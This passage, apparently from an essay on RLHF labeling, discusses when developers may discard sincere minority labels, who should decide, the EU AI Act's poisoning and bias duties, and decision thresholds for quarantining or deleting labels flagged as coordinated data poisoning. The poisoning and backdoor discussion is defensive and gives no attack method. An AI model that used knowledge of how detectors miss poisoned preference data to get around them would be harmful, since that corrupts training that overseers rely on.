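In the blasphemy case, a model that followed this advice could write the joke and mention why some people would object, which would represent the religious group's view without giving the group a veto. This doesn't help with nerve agents, since the instructions are just as dangerous with a fair account of the objections attached. Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason for changing a position, so their approach needs a contested standard too.

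Kazeev and Phan also want models to present a range of reasonable views wherever the floor doesn't apply, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the floor should cover. They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Sincere labelers whose preferences fell below the floor could then see that the developer had excluded their labels as harmful, and could dispute that judgment without first proving they were sincere.

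## Who should decide, and on what burden of proof

Whether a developer may overrule its labelers depends on what it asked them to do. A company can freely correct people it hired to apply its style guide, but if it invites the public to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, it can't fairly discard the answers it dislikes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that labelers can have, and each gives a sincere dissenter a different claim to be counted.

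### What the labels are for

In one role, which Coyne calls extension, labelers stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every answer. His clearest example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing labelers. A developer who uses labels this way has no reason to keep a label they disagree with, even if the labeler was honest.

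Labelers can also supply evidence about something the developer doesn't know. In research Anthropic published in 2022, the developers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter workers by how much they agreed. If labelers disagree about whether a medicine dose is correct, some of them must be wrong, and the developer can drop the labels that turn out to be wrong. But when the question is what a community finds offensive, disagreement is part of the answer. If 50 of 1,000 people choose B, deleting their labels would turn a correct finding of 5% into a false finding of zero.

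Coyne's remaining role is authority, in which the labelers make the decision, like a small legislature. He argues that being an annotator isn't enough to give someone this authority. The labelers would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would have to agree to accept their decisions. The other labelers could then outvote the 50, but the developer couldn't remove the 50 because of how they voted.

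The table applies these roles to the 50, using the kinds of question for which Coyne recommends each.

| Role of the labels | Example question | May the developer delete sincere labels for B? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | yes, if it prefers A |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | yes, if B is wrong |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | no |
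| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | no, but the majority may outvote them |

A developer can remove deceitful labels in all four cases, so the role matters mainly when labels are sincere. It also affects how much harm a false accusation does. Wrongly removing 50 members of a representative panel takes away their vote, which is worse than losing some useful labels by wrongly removing 50 honest people who were applying the developer's style guide.

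Developers often don't make clear whose standards labelers should apply. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that they could have judged this by company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. If 950 labelers followed company policy and 50 gave their own opinion, the 50 would look like dissenters or attackers, although both groups had answered honestly.

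A developer may also say that its labels represent the public while removing people who disagree with it. Coyne warns that this can make the labelers seem responsible for harmful answers when the developer has kept most of the control.

He sensibly recommends separate labeling processes for different kinds of questions, but a single answer about a politician can be inaccurate, offensive and partisan at once. The developer would need to ask labelers about each quality separately, because one overall choice doesn't show which quality they were judging.

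### Who could decide

Someone has to decide what role the labels play, which reasons justify excluding them, and whether a particular group is deceiving the developer. An and Du list part of this as an open problem. They ask who should choose the attacks that a learned voting rule must resist, and how to let others challenge that choice.

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they are responsible for the result. Coyne notes that treating labelers as extensions of the developer keeps responsibility with the developer, while treating them in the other roles divides it and could leave nobody accountable. Developers also have the account records and can act quickly. They can make their decisions easier to check by publishing rules for the chatbot's behavior. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge answers.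 If the principles are public, outsiders can compare them with what the chatbot does.

The main weakness of letting the developer decide is that it may benefit from calling dissent an attack. Suppose 50 users keep marking down flattering answers, while flattery keeps other users coming back. By calling the 50 a coordinated campaign, the company could discard feedback that costs it money while appearing to protect its users. Outsiders couldn't check the claim without the account records. A published rule against poisoning wouldn't solve this, because the company would still decide whom to accuse.

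Labelers have the advantage of having read the answers and the instructions, and they may notice when someone is paying their colleagues to cheat. But nobody chose them to represent the public. A vote among them would let the majority of 950 decide whether the minority of 50 should count, and any attackers among them would also vote.

Users have to live with the chatbot, so they have a strong claim to influence how it behaves. But as judges, they don't represent everyone it affects, such as someone a user wants to stalk. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, therefore count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public. They argue that stakeholders should have a say in how developers collect labels and how much developers trust each source, even though most stakeholders never label anything.

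Randomly chosen panels could represent this wider public. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen because it is representative, or legitimate for some other reason, writes the principles that a language model then applies. Bachmann and colleagues also describe "alignment assemblies", which the Collective Intelligence Project has tested for public deliberation about AI. Attackers can't volunteer for a random panel, and its members don't profit from the chatbot.

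However, a small minority may have nobody on the panel. A jury of 12 has a 54% chance of including no one from a group that is 5% of the population. A panel of 100 would include about five, who could explain their view but would still be outvoted. A developer can also ignore a panel unless it has agreed to be bound. For reasons like this, the Democracy Levels Framework, which Bachmann and colleagues cite, distinguishes minimal consultation from real collective control.

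Legislators can impose rules on an unwilling company, and voters can remove them from office. Courts can demand records and hear both sides. But legislatures and courts are both slow compared with model training, and judges can't examine every suspicious group of labelers. Governments may also want to call their critics a coordinated attack, so letting them decide doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

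It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Legislators or a public panel can decide which preferences count and how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. The developer can investigate and take temporary measures, and someone independent can hear appeals. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, decide how much weight each stakeholder group should have. They want to stop developers from using technical arguments to override the public. Someone would still have to set up the council, though choosing its members by lottery would limit that person's influence.

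### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act already contains rules on both poisoned and biased training data. The European Commission's *Article 15* page covers poisoning. High-risk AI systems must have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities to change their behaviour.

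It isn't obvious whether labelers count as unauthorized third parties. An outsider who bribes annotators presumably does, but the annotators themselves have permission to submit labels. The sentence on data poisoning doesn't mention unauthorized third parties, so a developer would be unwise to assume it can ignore an attack by its own annotators.

Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Developers must also look for, and take steps to reduce, biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A developer who deletes a religious minority's labels as errors could therefore make its data less representative and create a bias that it then has to correct. Article 10 would give much less protection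 to a minority that differs only in a formatting preference, such as for bullet points.

Article 10 also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure and represent. This gives them a reason to write down whether labels should reflect the company's judgment, a fact or people's preferences.

These duties cover only high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI used in products already covered by EU safety law, for example as a safety component, they start on 2 August 2028. The duties would probably cover a system trained on recruiters' preferences to rank job applicants, but usually not an ordinary chatbot.

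Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies that released such a model before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* lists duties to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. A poisoned preference dataset could be relevant to all three, but the cybersecurity duty doesn't mention data poisoning by name. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both the article that sets out these duties and Article 15.

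The July amendment also makes it easier to check whether a detector treats minorities unfairly. Under the new article reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, developers of any AI system may process sensitive personal data, such as people's religion, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases and other data, including anonymized data, wouldn't work. They must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A developer could use this permission to find out whether its poisoning detector mostly flags members of one religion, but the article doesn't require such checks for systems that aren't high-risk.

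None of these articles requires a developer to tell labelers when it deletes their labels. They also don't specify how sure the developer must be before deleting them, so whoever makes the decision still needs a standard of proof.

### When an alarm justifies action

Suppose a developer finds 200 consistent minorities in its data, of which 10 are coordinated attacks and 190 are sincere. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the sincere groups. On average, it raises 9 true alarms (90% of 10) and 9.5 false ones (5% of 190). The chance that a flagged group is an attack is therefore

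9 / (9 + 9.5) ≈ 49%

Although the detector classifies most groups correctly, a developer who deleted every flagged group would remove slightly more sincere groups than attacks.

This happens because sincere groups are much more common than attacks. If only 2 of the 200 groups were attacks, there would be 1.8 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so 15% of flagged groups would be attacks. The assumed false-alarm rate is also optimistic. Vargas, Emami and Traynor's classifier of Twitter campaigns seems to have wrongly flagged 20% to 30% of legitimate activity from unfamiliar groups. With 10 attacks among the 200 groups and a false-alarm rate of 25%, only 16% of flagged groups would be attacks.

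A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it has the same error rates, about 8.1 attacks and 0.5 sincere groups would fail both, so a group that failed both would have a 94% chance of being an attack. But if both checks flag groups for sharing an office network, the second adds almost no evidence.

How high the chance should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged group is an attack, M the cost of leaving an attack in the data, and D the cost of deleting a sincere group. Leaving the labels in has an expected cost of pM, and deleting them has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Deletion is better when

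pM > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (D + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the alarm in the example falls just short. If deleting a sincere group is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 80%.

The developer can usually also quarantine the labels, saving them but leaving them out of training while it investigates. The table gives an invented penalty for each choice. Quarantining attackers' labels still has a penalty because someone has to investigate them.

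| | Leave in | Quarantine | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group is an attack | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The group is sincere | 0 | 4 | 40 |

For a group with a 49% chance of being an attack, the expected loss is about 4.9 if the developer leaves the labels in, 2.5 if it quarantines them and 20.5 if it deletes them. If p is the probability of an attack, quarantine is better than leaving the labels in when 10p > p + 4(1 − p), or when p is above 31%. Deletion is better than quarantine only when 40(1 − p) < p + 4(1 − p), or when p is above 97%, so even a group that failed two independent checks should stay in quarantine.

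A more dangerous attack lowers the threshold for quarantine but not for deletion. If leaving an attack in does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, quarantine becomes worthwhile at about a 0.4% probability of attack. The threshold for deletion stays at 97%, because quarantine already keeps the labels out of the model. If a developer can wait, the seriousness of an attack therefore doesn't justify deleting labels on weaker evidence.

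At a threshold of 0.4%, however, the developer would have to quarantine every consistent minority, because the detector misses one attack and so even a group it didn't flag has about a 0.6% chance of being an attack. When a missed attack could do that much harm, it makes more sense to exclude the dangerous preference itself, whoever holds it.

The people who bear these costs should help set them. A developer may underestimate D, because dissenters suffer most when the developer wrongly deletes their labels. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the median is a good way to choose numerical thresholds, since extreme or strategic answers have limited influence on it. If five panel members propose 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the threshold is 90%.

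### Responses short of deletion

Some responses hurt sincere people so little that the developer can use them on a suspicion, or on everyone. Others require proof.

| Response | What a sincere group may lose | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Further questions | time, which the developer should pay for | nothing, if everyone gets them |
| The same cap on every group's weight | influence beyond its estimated share of users | nothing |
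| A separate model for testing | nothing | suspicion |
| Quarantine | influence on the next model | suspicion |
| Lower weight for one group | part of its influence | suspicion, for a limited time |
| Deletion | all its influence | proof of deceit, or a finding of harm |
| Closing accounts or withholding pay | income and future influence | proof about each person |

Before deleting an account's labels, the developer should have direct evidence of deceit by that account, such as payment records or recruitment messages. A high score from a detector should not be enough, because even a group that is almost certainly coordinated may include sincere people whom the attackers copied or joined.

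The developer should have to prove coordinated poisoning, because it holds the records and may benefit from the accusation. A sincere labeler can hardly prove that they never joined a secret plan. But if several accounts share payment details, the developer can reasonably ask their owners to show that they are different people, as long as the check doesn't expose anyone who has good reason to hide their identity.

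Quarantine needs a deadline, because labels held indefinitely are in effect deleted. The developer could promise to decide before the next major training run, or within a fixed number of weeks, and restore the labels if it has found no proof by then. It should also avoid using quarantined labels to find and remove similar ones. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a principle from voting theory that nobody should be worse off for having expressed a preference. If the developer trained a detector on the labels from the 50, and it then removed labels from other people who prefer B, the 50 would have been better off not submitting theirs.

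A developer can cap every group's weight without accusing anyone, so a cap is suitable even without an alarm. It does little against a backdoor, though, because a backdoor needs only a small share of the labels. A developer that cuts only one group's weight is acting on a suspicion about that group and should explain why.

A separate model trained with the disputed labels is most useful as a private test. Releasing it to the group's members would be appropriate only if the disagreement were a harmless difference in style and the developer had no reason to think attackers had joined the group.

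The developer should tell labelers when it has quarantined or deleted their labels, give the reason and explain how to respond. The reason should be specific enough for an honest labeler to answer, such as "We suspect that these accounts belong to one person" rather than "Your labels failed a quality check." Giving notice can also alert attackers that they have been detected, so the developer may need to hide the details of its detector. In that case, an independent reviewer should see the full evidence and decide whether it is strong enough to justify the action.

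The person reviewing an appeal should not work for the team that raised the alarm, and should have the power to restore removed labels. Restoring labels to the dataset doesn't change a model already trained without them, so appeals about a large group should finish before training starts. If an appeal succeeds later, the developer should include the labels in the next run. Attackers may appeal too, and one person with 50 accounts could send 50 convincing letters. The reviewer can treat the letters as one case and ask for evidence that the accounts belong to different people.

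Individual notices won't reach everyone, since someone who clicked thumbs-down without logging in may have left no address, so the developer can also publish how many labels it has quarantined, deleted and restored, with separate figures for deceit and harm. An outside auditor could investigate a random sample of the deletions and estimate how many were mistaken. If the auditor found that half the groups deleted for deceit were sincere, the developer could not justify further deletions on the same kind of evidence.

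The auditor should also check whether the same communities' labels keep being removed. Bachmann and colleagues use the term temporal fairness for the general question of whether a series of decisions repeatedly disregards the same people. A single false alarm about a religious group may be chance, but if the false alarm recurs in every training run, the detector is probably reacting to something the group's members share for innocent reasons.
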